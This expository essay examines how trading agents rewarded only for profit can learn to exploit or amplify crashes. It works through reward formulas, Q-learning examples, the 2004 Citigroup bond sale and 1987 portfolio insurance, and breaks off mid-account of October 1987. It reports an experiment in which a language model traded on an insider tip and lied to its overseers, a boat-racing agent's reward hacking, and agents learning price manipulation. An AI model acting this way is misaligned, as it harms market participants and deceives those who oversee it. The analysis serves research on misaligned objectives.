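# Trading agents rewarded only for profit, and the crashes and political shocks they can exploit or make worse

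## Trading agents, profit rewards and the shocks their models leave out

A trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places trades, either by fixed rules or by a strategy it has learned. Its designers usually give it one measurable goal, profit. People also want reasonably stable prices, and banks, currencies and governments that keep working. Profit is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the designers or society want. If an agent's trades can make a crash or a political shock more likely or larger, and the agent gains when that happens, learning can favour those trades even though the shock appears nowhere in the agent's model.

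Human traders came close to this pattern in 2004, using ordinary software. In July, Citigroup encouraged its European government bond desk to raise profits and develop new strategies. On the morning of 2 August, the desk sold about €11.3 billion of bonds, roughly an average day's trading, in 18 seconds on MTS, an electronic platform whose dealers had to keep quoting prices. Prices in a sample of the bonds fell by between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent, and the total on offer in the targeted bonds shrank from about €12.4 billion to €195 million within ten minutes. An hour later the desk bought €3.8 billion of bonds, some for less than it had sold them for. It made $18.2 million on the day. In its *Final Notice* (2005), the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, took the profit away and added a £4 million penalty. It penalised Citigroup for lack of care and weak controls, not manipulation.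 The traders had oversold by accident, because they expected 20 to 30 per cent of their orders to fail and almost none did.

### How a trading agent is built

*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for learning programs, includes about the simplest trading agent one could build. It trades euros against dollars within the day. At each step it observes the state of the market and its own current position. It can then go long (buy a fixed amount, which pays if the euro rises), stay flat (hold nothing) or go short (sell borrowed euros, which pays if the euro falls). Its reward at each step is

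rₜ = aₜ₋₁(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) − c|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|

where p is the price, c is the trading fee, and a is the position, counted here as +1 for long, 0 for flat and −1 for short. If the agent is short while the euro falls from 1.10 to 1.09 dollars, it earns 0.01 per euro, less any fee for changing position. It earns the same 0.01 whether the fall came from a news report, from other people's panic or from its own selling.

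More elaborate agents add up such rewards over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives the general form, in which the agent searches for the strategy with the highest expected total of γᵗ·u(R, x) over all steps t. R is the return after costs, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and x holds extra considerations. The paper's examples of x are the agent's losses from its peak, its inventory and its funding, which all concern the agent's own account. A designer could add a term for the health of the whole market, but would first need a way to measure it.

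Agents also differ in where the strategy comes from. In a fixed-rule program a person has written it down, for instance as an instruction to sell once the price drops below a certain level. A reinforcement-learning agent works out its strategy by trial and error, learning which actions bring the most reward. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a common version called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every trade it corrects one entry. The standard rule is

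Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward just received, and the last term the best estimate for the new situation s′. The number α sets how much the newest experience counts against the old estimate. A separate setting controls how often the agent tries something other than its current favourite, and designers generally let that rate fall as the estimates improve. The table holds no explanation of why an action pays. If selling into a weak market keeps bringing reward, the entry for selling in a weak market goes up.

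Language-model agents are built around the kind of system that runs a chatbot. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the agent takes in prices, news and charts, consults a memory of past trades, reasons in words, and places an order. An ordinary prediction model only produces a forecast. Some of these agents adapt only through their notes and the text in front of them, while others are trained further, so agents that look alike can differ in whether they have learned. Their goals can be given as plain instructions, which can conflict. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) recounts an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and to maximise profit. When given a private tip, the model traded on it and then lied to its overseers. By July 2026, retail customers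 had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for such agents at the broker Robinhood, by the company's own count.

An agent's training environment determines whether it can learn how its own trades change prices. This effect, called price impact, occurs because a large order uses up the available buyers or sellers, so the next trade happens at a worse price. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) notes that many studies train agents in settings that leave out price impact. The usual reason is the training data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) reviews studies of programs that quote prices to buyers and sellers. Most of these studies used historical records, and the next largest group used simulated traders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) points out that historical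 records do not respond to an agent's orders. Even if the agent sells a billion euros' worth of assets in training, the next recorded price stays the same.

An agent trained on such a record can learn to profit from falls but not to cause them. When it trades in a real market, its sales do move prices, so it may deepen a fall, an effect it could not have learned about in training. An agent can learn to cause falls if it trains in a simulated market that responds to its trades, or if it keeps learning during live trading, because its reward then includes the profits it makes by moving prices.

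### Why profit is only a proxy

There is a good case for rewarding profit. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, says in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that markets provide two services. One is liquidity, which means that people who want to pass on a financial risk can find someone to take it at a known price. The other is information, because a fair price sums up what traders know and lets businesses plan around it. A trader who finds and buys an underpriced asset makes money and also moves the price towards its fair level, even without intending the public benefit.

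Profitable trades don't always move prices toward fair value, though. Hall describes traders who study the flow of orders and pay little attention to what an asset is worth. Such a trader will sell an asset that is already underpriced if more selling is on the way, pushing it further from its fair price. Rational, far-sighted speculators can also push prices away from fair value, although economists usually presume that they calm the market by buying low and selling high. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) showed that this can happen when the market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A speculator can then profit by buying early and setting off these investors' buying, which raises the price further. Adding more speculators can make prices swing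 more widely.

A trade can also make money for the trader without producing anything for anyone else. Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, gives the example of two people with one umbrella and an even chance of rain. If neither knows the weather, they have the same prospects. If one secretly learns the forecast, that person gets the umbrella exactly when it rains. The pair still has only one umbrella, and any money spent on the forecast is a loss to them as a whole. Stiglitz is more critical of short-term capital flows between countries, whose swings impose costs on workers and firms throughout an economy. Those costs are an externality, meaning that they fall on people other than the one who decides, and they are not counted in the trader's profit.

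Objective misspecification means giving an agent a goal that leaves out or misstates something that matters. For a human trader, law, reputation and conscience partly make up for such omissions and errors, but a program has only what its designers put into its goal, its limits and its training. Hall warns that whatever measure the reward specifies becomes the target, so a proxy that tracked the real aim at first can stop tracking it once an agent pursues the proxy hard enough.

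### How a shock ends up outside the model

An unmodelled shock is a sudden event, such as a crash or a change of government policy, that the agent's model omits or treats as beyond its influence. Sometimes the data contain no such event. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, according to an earlier paper by Danielsson and Uthemann, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), so even a long record holds very few. Hall notes that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which nearly collapsed in 1998, estimated its possible losses from data that did not go back to the turbulence of 1987. Policy shocks are even harder to capture. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that officials like to stay vague about how they would react to a crisis, and often do not know until they are in one.

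Other models include crashes but treat them as coming from outside the market. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* uses the established distinction between exogenous risk, which analysts measure from past prices as if no trader could affect it, and endogenous risk, which arises from traders reacting to one another. Statistical methods handle exogenous risk well, but endogenous risk becomes visible mainly in extreme stress, when everyone tries to exit the market at once. Training an agent on a fixed record of prices treats all risk as exogenous.

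The time horizon can also exclude a shock from the reward. An agent that closes its positions every evening has no reward term for what happens next week. Discounting has a similar effect even without a cut-off. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of its size.

An agent with any of these gaps can still make money from a crash. It is rewarded for the gain whether or not its model includes the event that caused the crash.

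### Being hurt, exploiting and amplifying

A trader can be related to a shock in several ways, and a small calculation helps to distinguish them. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2002) uses the price equation p = μ − λ(S − X), where μ is the asset's expected final payoff, S is the total supply and X is the amount that large traders hold. Ordinary long-term investors hold the rest, and λ is the price cut needed to make them take one more unit. If μ is 100, λ is 0.05 and long-term investors hold 200 units, the price is 90. If a large fund then gets into trouble and has to sell 40 units to these investors, the price drops to 88.

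The shock hurts anyone who holds the asset and has to sell at that point. A small trader who had already bet on a fall makes 2 per unit, and the price would have reached 88 without that bet. This trader is exploiting the shock, which means profiting from it without changing its likelihood or size. If a second large trader sees the fund in trouble and sells 20 units alongside it, the price falls to 87 instead. That trader is amplifying the shock, which means making a shock more likely or larger, knowingly or not. Whether the sale is profitable depends on the price at which the trader buys back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that such selling can earn a good profit in an illiquid market and can even push a solvent trader into distress. They also found that large traders steady prices most of the time but destabilise them in crises, so a long calm record is weak evidence of how the same traders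 will act under stress.

These relations can overlap. A crash hurts a fund that has a rule to sell after losses, and the fund's selling makes the crash worse. Many small actors can also amplify a shock together. In a bank run, each depositor is small but has more reason to withdraw as others do. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it.

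Hall illustrates the contrast with two imagined agents. "Val" trades on fair value and does well in the conditions it trained on, but badly when they change suddenly, as LTCM did. "Flo" models the behaviour of other traders. It may learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to amplify any shock. Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said he was not seeing it in markets in 2024.

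### Failed models, wrong goals and misuse

An agent can do harm because its model fails, because its goal is wrong or because someone misuses it. Hall's example of model failure comes from image recognition, where a change too small for the eye to notice led a network to label a panda a gibbon with high confidence. The market equivalent would be a tiny price movement that flips an agent from "buy" to "strong sell". An agent with the wrong goal does harm by doing exactly what its designers asked.

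*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* likewise treats misalignment as a separate channel from malicious use and misinformed use. Malicious use includes deliberately creating market stress, which lets those who know it is coming profit. Misinformed use means relying on a system without understanding how it behaves. The Citigroup traders came close to this when sale confirmations arrived late and they assumed the software had failed, so they ran it again.

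Spoofing, or misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel, can have different causes. A person who programs a machine to spoof is misusing it, while an agent that learns to spoof by trial and error because it is profitable has the wrong goal. The remedy depends on the cause. More data and better training should help with a failing model, but they may make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous, because a more capable agent is better at finding harmful trades that make money.

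### Four questions for each case

The evidence comes from real markets, simulations and pure argument. Four questions apply to all of it: whether the agent learned its behaviour or a person programmed it, whether its goal was profit, whether it changed the chance or size of the shock or only profited from it, and whether this happened in a real market. The agent's goal matters because a program that sells to limit losses or complete an order can deepen a crash without any profit motive.

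In the Citigroup case, people devised the strategy to make a profit, and no learning agent was involved. Their selling caused prices to fall in a real market, although most recovered about half the drop within an hour. The Financial Services Authority called it uncommon for one participant's trading alone to cause such a movement. The case is good evidence that a single trader can move a large market and profit, but it is not evidence that a learning agent would discover the same trades.

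Cases where the answer to all four questions is yes are hard to document, because there are no available data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein gives this as the reason for studying learning agents in simulated markets. He also argues that the results should carry over well to real markets, since a program, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of being in a laboratory rather than a market. That is a fair point about the agent, but the researchers choose who else trades in the simulated market and how, so a strategy that is profitable there may not be profitable against real traders.

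## How a reward for profit alone can favour a worse shock

A shock hurts Hall's imagined agent Val, which trades on fair value, but can benefit Flo, which predicts what other traders will do. A shock can force many traders to sell at once, and Flo can sell ahead of them. Hall points out that fast trading programs already make such predictions over very short periods, for instance by sending small orders and watching the response. He asks why an agent that benefits from shocks would not try to make them more likely or larger. He adds that this incentive could go unnoticed on normal days and become visible only when a shock arrives.

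### The general form

Write p(a) for the chance of a shock when the agent follows strategy a. Let g be the extra profit the agent makes if the shock happens, and c(a) what the strategy costs if it doesn't. The agent's expected profit is

g·p(a) − c(a)

Society's objective also counts L, the loss that the shock imposes on everyone else, including whoever took the other side of the agent's bets:

(g − L)·p(a) − c(a)

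Suppose another strategy raises the chance of the shock by Δp and costs Δc more. The agent prefers it whenever g·Δp exceeds Δc. L doesn't appear in that condition, so the agent makes the same choice whether the shock costs other people ten dollars or ten billion. If the agent's winnings come from other traders, L is at least as large as g, and society always loses from the change.

A profit reward produces this preference only under three conditions, called gain, influence and feedback here. The agent has to gain from the shock, its actions have to affect how likely or how large the shock is, and the process that shapes its behaviour has to register the gain. Val doesn't meet the gain condition because it loses money in a shock. A small trader who has bet on a fall gains from the shock but cannot influence it. An agent that trained once on recorded prices and then stopped learning may have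 both gain and influence, but it never gets feedback about its influence.

An agent can learn from feedback without knowing what a shock is. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players. It had no concept of a race and kept circling because that earned points.

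### A worked example

Suppose an agent can place a bet each day that pays 100 if the market crashes and loses 1 if it doesn't. With a 1 per cent chance of a crash, the bet earns 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 on average. The agent can also sell into a thin market, one with few buyers, which costs it 1 more and raises the chance of a crash to 3 per cent. Selling raises its average profit to 0.03 × 100 − 0.97 × 1 − 1 = 1.03, which doesn't include the 10,000 that a crash costs other people.

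| Strategy | Chance of a crash | Agent's average profit | Expected loss to others | Average profit in a simulator with the chance fixed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only | 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Bet and sell | 3% | 1.03 | 300 | −0.99 |

Selling adds 1.02 to the agent's average daily profit and 200 to the expected loss of everyone else.

A Q-learning agent can reach this preference with a table of two numbers, one for each strategy. Suppose α, the weight on the newest experience, is 0.01 and the agent counts only the current day's reward. From a starting value of zero, a crash adds about 0.99 to the entry for selling, and a quiet day takes off about 0.02. With three crashes in every hundred days, that entry eventually hovers around 1.03, while the entry for betting alone hovers around 0.01. The table has no entry for crashes or for the agent's effect on them, and that effect changes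 the entries only by changing the number of good days.

In a simulator that fixes the chance at 1 per cent, selling only adds a cost, so the agent learns to avoid it. A firm that tested the agent there would find nothing wrong. The test is a poor guide to live trading if the agent keeps learning, because the same learning rule will then operate in a market where selling is profitable.

A charge for each crash can change which strategy the agent prefers. If the agent pays a charge F for every crash, whether or not it has bet, betting alone earns 0.01 − 0.01F and the other strategy earns 1.03 − 0.03F, so betting alone earns more once F passes 51. That is about half a per cent of the damage, so the designer doesn't need an accurate estimate of what a crash costs other people. But the charge has to rise with the size of the agent's bets. If the bet is ten times larger and the selling costs the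 same, the threshold rises to 960.

The same arithmetic explains Hall's remark about normal days. Suppose selling can't cause a crash but can deepen one, which raises the payoff of the bet. On an ordinary day, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, selling at a cost of 1 is worthwhile only if it adds more than 100 to the payoff in a crash. Once a crash has begun, it only has to add more than 1. An agent could therefore trade harmlessly for years, then start making a crash worse on the day prices fall.

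### Are shocks too rare to learn from?

A learning agent needs examples, and crashes are rare. In the worked example, daily results vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 for the bet alone and 17 for betting and selling. Telling the two strategies apart at two standard errors, a common threshold in statistics, takes about 1,500 daily trials of each. A simulator can run those quickly, but live trading would take about six years for each strategy, and an agent confined to one market would have to try them in turn.

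A learning agent, though, will act on a smaller difference than the two standard errors a scientist would look for. If it tries each strategy for 100 days and then chooses the one with the higher average, it has about a 78 per cent chance of choosing selling, after less than a year of trading. A firm can also pool experience by running the program in a hundred separate markets, which gives it 1,500 trials of each strategy in about thirty trading days.

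The objection is stronger for the largest shocks. If the crash is ten times rarer and pays ten times as much, the number of trials needed for each strategy rises to about 16,000, or 63 years of trading days. Systemic financial crises are rarer still, and nobody can run a hundred separate copies of a national banking system outside a simulation. An agent learning by trial and error in live markets is therefore much more likely to find ways to cause small crashes in single assets than a national crisis. It could still learn to cause a larger shock in a realistic enough simulation, or carry over a habit it learned from small crashes.

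In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested how much data such learning needs and found that noise matters as much as rarity. Their simulated market has a loophole. Each order moves the price permanently, but large orders move it only slightly more than small ones. In the main setting, an order ten times the size moves it only about 26 per cent more. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large orders without pushing it all the way back. The agent must begin and end with no holdings, so on average it can profit only from its own effect on prices.

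In a simulated market with a built-in loophole for price manipulation, Tsaknaki and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning agent, which had no prior model of the market, with a conventional method, which started from the correct equations and estimated their parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate levels of random price movement, the learning agent found profitable manipulation even from quite limited data and did better than the conventional method. When prices were calm, the conventional method did better because it could estimate the parameters almost exactly. When prices were very volatile, no method found the loophole. The experiment involved no crash, but it shows that an agent can learn to profit from its own influence on prices without a model of that influence, and that enough noise prevents this.

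### Selection can do the work of learning

A harmful strategy can spread even if no agent learns anything. Investors move money towards funds with good results, and firms keep the programs that make money and switch off the rest. Hall describes this as self-reinforcing, since the better performer attracts capital and the others leave. He watched it happen to human traders who used to race to react to economic announcements. If some programs happen to sell into thin markets and then profit from crashes, they will grow.

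Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a process of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learning programs that change the data they later receive, as a trading agent does when its sales make a crash more likely. In one of their examples, a program raises the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting a rise. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the program behaves as if it didn't, and they asked what makes a program start acting on one.

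In one experiment, an agent played a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to maximise only the current round's reward and never cooperate. An ordinary learning program behaved that way. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each was still learning only from the current round. Selling into a thin market has much the same structure, with a cost now and a possible gain later.

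Plain Q-learning sometimes did the same without selection, and in three runs out of five the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A Q-learning agent mostly repeats the action it values most highly, so each cooperative move usually came straight after another and coincided with the reward the earlier move had earned. The table credited that reward to the current move. Five runs of a toy game are weak evidence about markets, but they suggest that setting an agent to ignore the future doesn't reliably stop it responding to delayed gains. A larger simulation modelled a system that recommends news. In it, selection led programs to change their users' interests faster and further, but only when the programs' predictions were more than 60 per cent accurate.

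The argument from selection is weaker when funds compete in a single market, because a crash pays everyone who has bet on it. In the worked example, a fund that bets while another does the selling earns 0.03 × 100 − 0.97 × 1 = 2.03 on average, and the seller earns only 1.03. Investors who follow results would move their money to the free rider, and once the selling stopped, the chance of a crash would drop back to 1 per cent. Krueger and colleagues used this effect as a remedy by rotating agents among copies of the same environment, so that one agent's sacrifice benefited another. Rotation brought cooperation close to the ordinary level in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. Selection should favour the seller more strongly if each strategy trades its own thin market, or if a firm compares strategies in separate simulations, because no free rider can then collect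 the gain.

### Making a shock worse by accident

Hall expects agents like Val to amplify shocks even though Val has no reason to want a crash. As more money follows one strategy, it takes more borrowing to keep up returns, which makes the strategy more sensitive to any change in conditions. Firms may also settle on the same best model and then trade in the same direction. Similar rules for selling after losses also make them trade in the same direction. Here the agents only influence the crash. They lose from it, and nothing in their training connects it with their own sales.

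*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, argues that learning agents can drain a market of liquidity and slow its recovery, even though no agent intends this, because developers train them to maximise profit or cut trading costs and don't reward them for keeping markets liquid. The survey cites Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), who found that a higher density of learning agents can bring larger price swings, thinner markets and slower recovery. It also warns that most evidence on such agents comes from simulated markets.

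A charge per crash works less well against this kind of harm. Suppose a thousand agents each save 0.1 on average by selling when prices dip, and together they raise the chance of a crash by two percentage points. They save 100 in total and cost other people 200. Each agent adds only 0.002 of a percentage point to the risk, so selling stays worthwhile unless every agent is charged more than 5,000 per crash. A charge of 51 was enough in the earlier example, where one agent had all the influence.

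### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

The worked example assumes that profit and stability conflict. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such a conflict becomes unavoidable. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a best state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible value.

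That may be harmless if the lowest value isn't very low. Their main theorem gives two conditions for serious harm. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the reward must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete reward then eventually takes the person below any given level of well-being. In their example, a recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not for diversity of content or the well-being of the community. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

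A market only partly fits these assumptions. Stability can fall very low, but profit and stability don't always conflict, since a trader who corrects a wrong price makes money and helps the market. The theorem describes an agent that has used up every harmless way of making money, and a small fund with a few strategies is far from doing that. It also assumes that the reward never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent can do good if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people keep revising the reward and the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. Revision is hard to rely on in a market where a sale like Citigroup's takes seconds.

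Whether a proxy does harm also depends on how often it is badly wrong. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal when the proxy is very high. If both parts follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, pushing up the proxy still pushes up the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the goal rises by about 0.8 units for each extra unit of a very high proxy.

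Their second example has a heavy-tailed discrepancy, meaning extreme values are fairly common, and its largest values tend to occur when the goal is low. A very high proxy then indicates a very large discrepancy, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. For a trading agent, the discrepancy is the loss to other people that isn't included in profit. An agent that earns small amounts on ordinary days and very large amounts in crashes looks more like the heavy-tailed case, because it earns most on the days when other people lose most. An agent that earns a steady fee for matching buyers with sellers looks more like the bell curves.

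A broader result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concerns an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, regardless of how it achieves them. Under the paper's conditions, a reward that keeps such an agent safe must contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe because causing a disaster takes skill. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still leaves the agent useful.

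The proof relies on the strong assumption that knowing how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed would still be enormous. They are writing about systems far more capable than people, so the theorem is weak evidence about a program that can only buy and sell. They also point out that a designer can usually correct a reward once a particular failure is known but can't list every failure in advance, and this applies to trading programs too. In the worked example, a charge of 51 works because the designer already knows which event to charge for. An agent facing that charge could still profit from a run on a fund or a change of government policy.

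Adding the missing goals to the reward may not be enough either, if profit still counts for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable final goal but then spends a long time in an ordinary state earning little. If the reward also gives even slight credit for an intermediate goal, the agent earns more reward by staying at that intermediate goal indefinitely. Profit is also a means, since people value it for what it lets them do. The example depends on the final goal being slow to repeat, and a market may not work that way.

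### Forecasts that come true because traders act on them

An agent that influences a shock also changes the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of forecasts that affect what they forecast. It mentions share prices as one case, because predictions drive trading, which drives prices. Outdated models are usually retrained on newer data, and the paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

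Suppose the chance of a crash is 1 per cent plus half the chance that a widely used model forecasts, because its users sell in response to the forecast. Trained on old data, the model forecasts 1 per cent, and the real chance becomes 1.5 per cent. Retraining raises the forecast to 1.5 per cent, which raises the real chance to 1.75 per cent. The process settles at 2 per cent, where the forecast equals the real chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Half of the risk now comes from people using the model, but because the model is accurate, checking its accuracy won't reveal this.

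Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards enough in every direction, and a small change in the model does not cause a large change in the data. Markets can violate the last condition, for example when a slightly lower forecast sets off automatic selling. Retraining can also settle on a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes settings where that model has the worst possible performance once its own effects on the data are counted.

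A forecaster that takes its own influence into account has a different incentive. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias partly follows the forecast. If the coin would favour one side by 10 percentage points on its own, and a fifth of the forecast's bias is added to that, retraining settles on a forecast bias of 12.5 points, which is correct given its own effect. The forecast with the smallest average error has a bias of 16.7 points. It overstates the coin's bias, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Even without a profit motive, a reward for accuracy can therefore favour changing the outcome over describing it correctly.

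*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most reinforcement learning ignores the agent's effect on its surroundings. Earlier methods that did account for this effect retrained the agent until its strategy was stable, but a stable strategy need not earn the highest reward. The 2025 paper aims for the highest reward with the agent's effect included. A trading agent trained this way would be better at finding ways to profit from its own influence.

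Traders have a reason to want such methods. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, modelled a market where the price drifts towards the value implied by whichever strategy most traders use. The change in the price s over a short time dt is

ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW

where r is the value implied by the common strategy, ε the strength of the pull and σdW the random part. Traders who use the standard methods treat the price as if they had no effect on it. A trader who knows about the pull can predict part of the price movement and profit from the others, and in simulations the advantage grew as ε rose. The model contains no crashes, and Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that it has a stable state where nobody gains by changing strategy. But it gives firms a commercial reason to build agents that account for their effect on prices, and so to supply the feedback that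 training on a fixed record leaves out.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating performative prediction as just Goodhart's law under a new name. The two problems are separate, but a trading agent can have both. Profit is an incomplete target even for an agent with no influence on the market, and a forecast can shift a market even if the forecaster wants only to be accurate. Flo has both problems, since its target is incomplete and the market responds to what it does.

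### Human traders already have this incentive

Hall grants that human traders have the same incentive in principle, and says that the Financial Conduct Authority, the current British regulator, deals with it through rules against market abuse. This is a fair objection to any claim that profit-seeking programs create a new motive. The Citigroup traders, for example, profited from a fall they had caused without using a learning program. If programs are more dangerous, it must be because they differ from people in some other way.

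A person considering selling into a thin market can weigh the chance of a fine, a lost career or prison. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, a fine above 510 per crash has the same average effect in the worked example as a certain charge of 51. But a Q-learning agent responds only to what reaches its reward. In the Citigroup case, the British penalty came the year after the trades. A penalty that a firm pays that late does not change the agent's table unless somebody includes it in the reward. Hall suggests training agents to follow the regulator's rules, which would be one way to do this.

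The law may also fit programs badly. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the existing rules developed around human intent and accountability, and an agent whose table entry for selling has drifted upwards has no intent for a prosecutor to prove. Hall answers that the manager who runs the program remains responsible for what it does. But this deters the manager only if the manager can tell that a strategy is profitable because it makes crashes more likely. In the worked example, the account would show many small losses and an occasional large gain, as would the account of a fund that was good at predicting crashes.

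Programs can also try far more strategies than people can, and a firm can copy a successful one at once. But a trial-and-error learner has to make the harmful trade by chance before it can learn to prefer it, while a person can think of a scheme without having tried it.

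## Automated selling in the crashes of 1987 and 2010

Large American investors sold according to fixed rules in the crashes of October 1987 and 6 May 2010. The 1987 rule called for more selling as prices fell, and the 2010 rule called for more selling as trading volume rose. Neither rule accounted for the effect of the selling itself on the market. Official investigators concluded that this selling played a leading part in both crashes, but how large a part is still disputed.

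### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance was a service that pension funds and other large investors bought in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. It imitated a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Someone who owns a share worth 100 and a put with a fixed price of 100 can't lose more than they paid for the put. Portfolio insurers sold as prices fell and bought as prices rose, in amounts calculated to give the same result without buying puts.

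Suppose a share starts at 100 and moves up or down by 10 in each of two periods, with interest at zero. A put with a fixed price of 100 is worth 5 at the start. An investor who pays 5 for it ends with 115 if the share finishes at 120, and with 95 if it finishes at 100 or 80. To get the same result by trading alone, the investor holds the following fraction of a share:

h = (W_up − W_down) / (P_up − P_down)

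Here W is the portfolio's target value after the next move, and P is the share price after that move. At the start the targets are 105 after a rise and 95 after a fall, so h is 10/20, and the investor keeps half a share and 50 in cash. If the price drops to 90, the portfolio is worth 95. The target is now 95 whatever happens next, so h is zero and the investor sells the other half. If the price instead rises to 110, h is 1 and the investor buys the half share back. The cost of 5 comes from selling after falls and buying after rises.

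Real models used many small steps. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that a typical model called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures instead of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade and several large insurers had no authority to trade their clients' shares. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date, so its seller gains when the index falls, and this gain offsets the loss on shares the investor still owns.

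### What the method took for granted

The calculation assumes that the investor can trade at every price on the way down. If the share in the example falls from 100 to 80 in a single jump, the investor still holds half of it and ends with 90 instead of 95.

It also assumes that the investor's own sales don't move the price. If the price reaches 90 but the second half share sells at only 84 per share, the investor ends with 92. One small fund could safely ignore this effect, but when a large group of funds follows similar formulas, their sales lower the price, which triggers more selling by all of them.

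A rough calculation shows how much the amount of insured money matters. Suppose that $60 billion is under portfolio insurance, that each 1 per cent fall in prices leads to $1.2 billion of sales (the typical rate above), and that each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. Every 1 per cent fall then causes a further fall of 0.6 per cent, and news that would otherwise have lowered prices by 4 per cent lowers them by 4/(1 − 0.6), or 10 per cent. With a quarter as much insured money, the same news lowers prices by 4.7 per cent. With $120 billion insured, each round of selling is bigger than the one before, and prices keep falling until some other buyer steps in.

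The Task Force put the real total at $60 to $90 billion and found that it had more than quadrupled during 1987, so earlier experience with the strategy was a poor guide to how it would perform that October. Pension funds had also bought more shares as the market rose because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market quickly. The strategy therefore helped raise prices before it contributed to their fall.

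Imitating a put also hides information that buying one would reveal. If many investors buy real puts, the price of puts rises, which shows that demand for protection is high. The economist Sanford Grossman argued in the late 1980s that trading formulas provide no such signal, so potential stock buyers don't know how much money to keep ready.

### October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the American trade deficit turned out to be about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 10 per cent. The Task Force estimated that the insurers had by then sold less than $4 billion of shares, when their models required sales of at least $12 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70 per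 cent of its remaining shares on Monday, though the Task Force called this case extreme.

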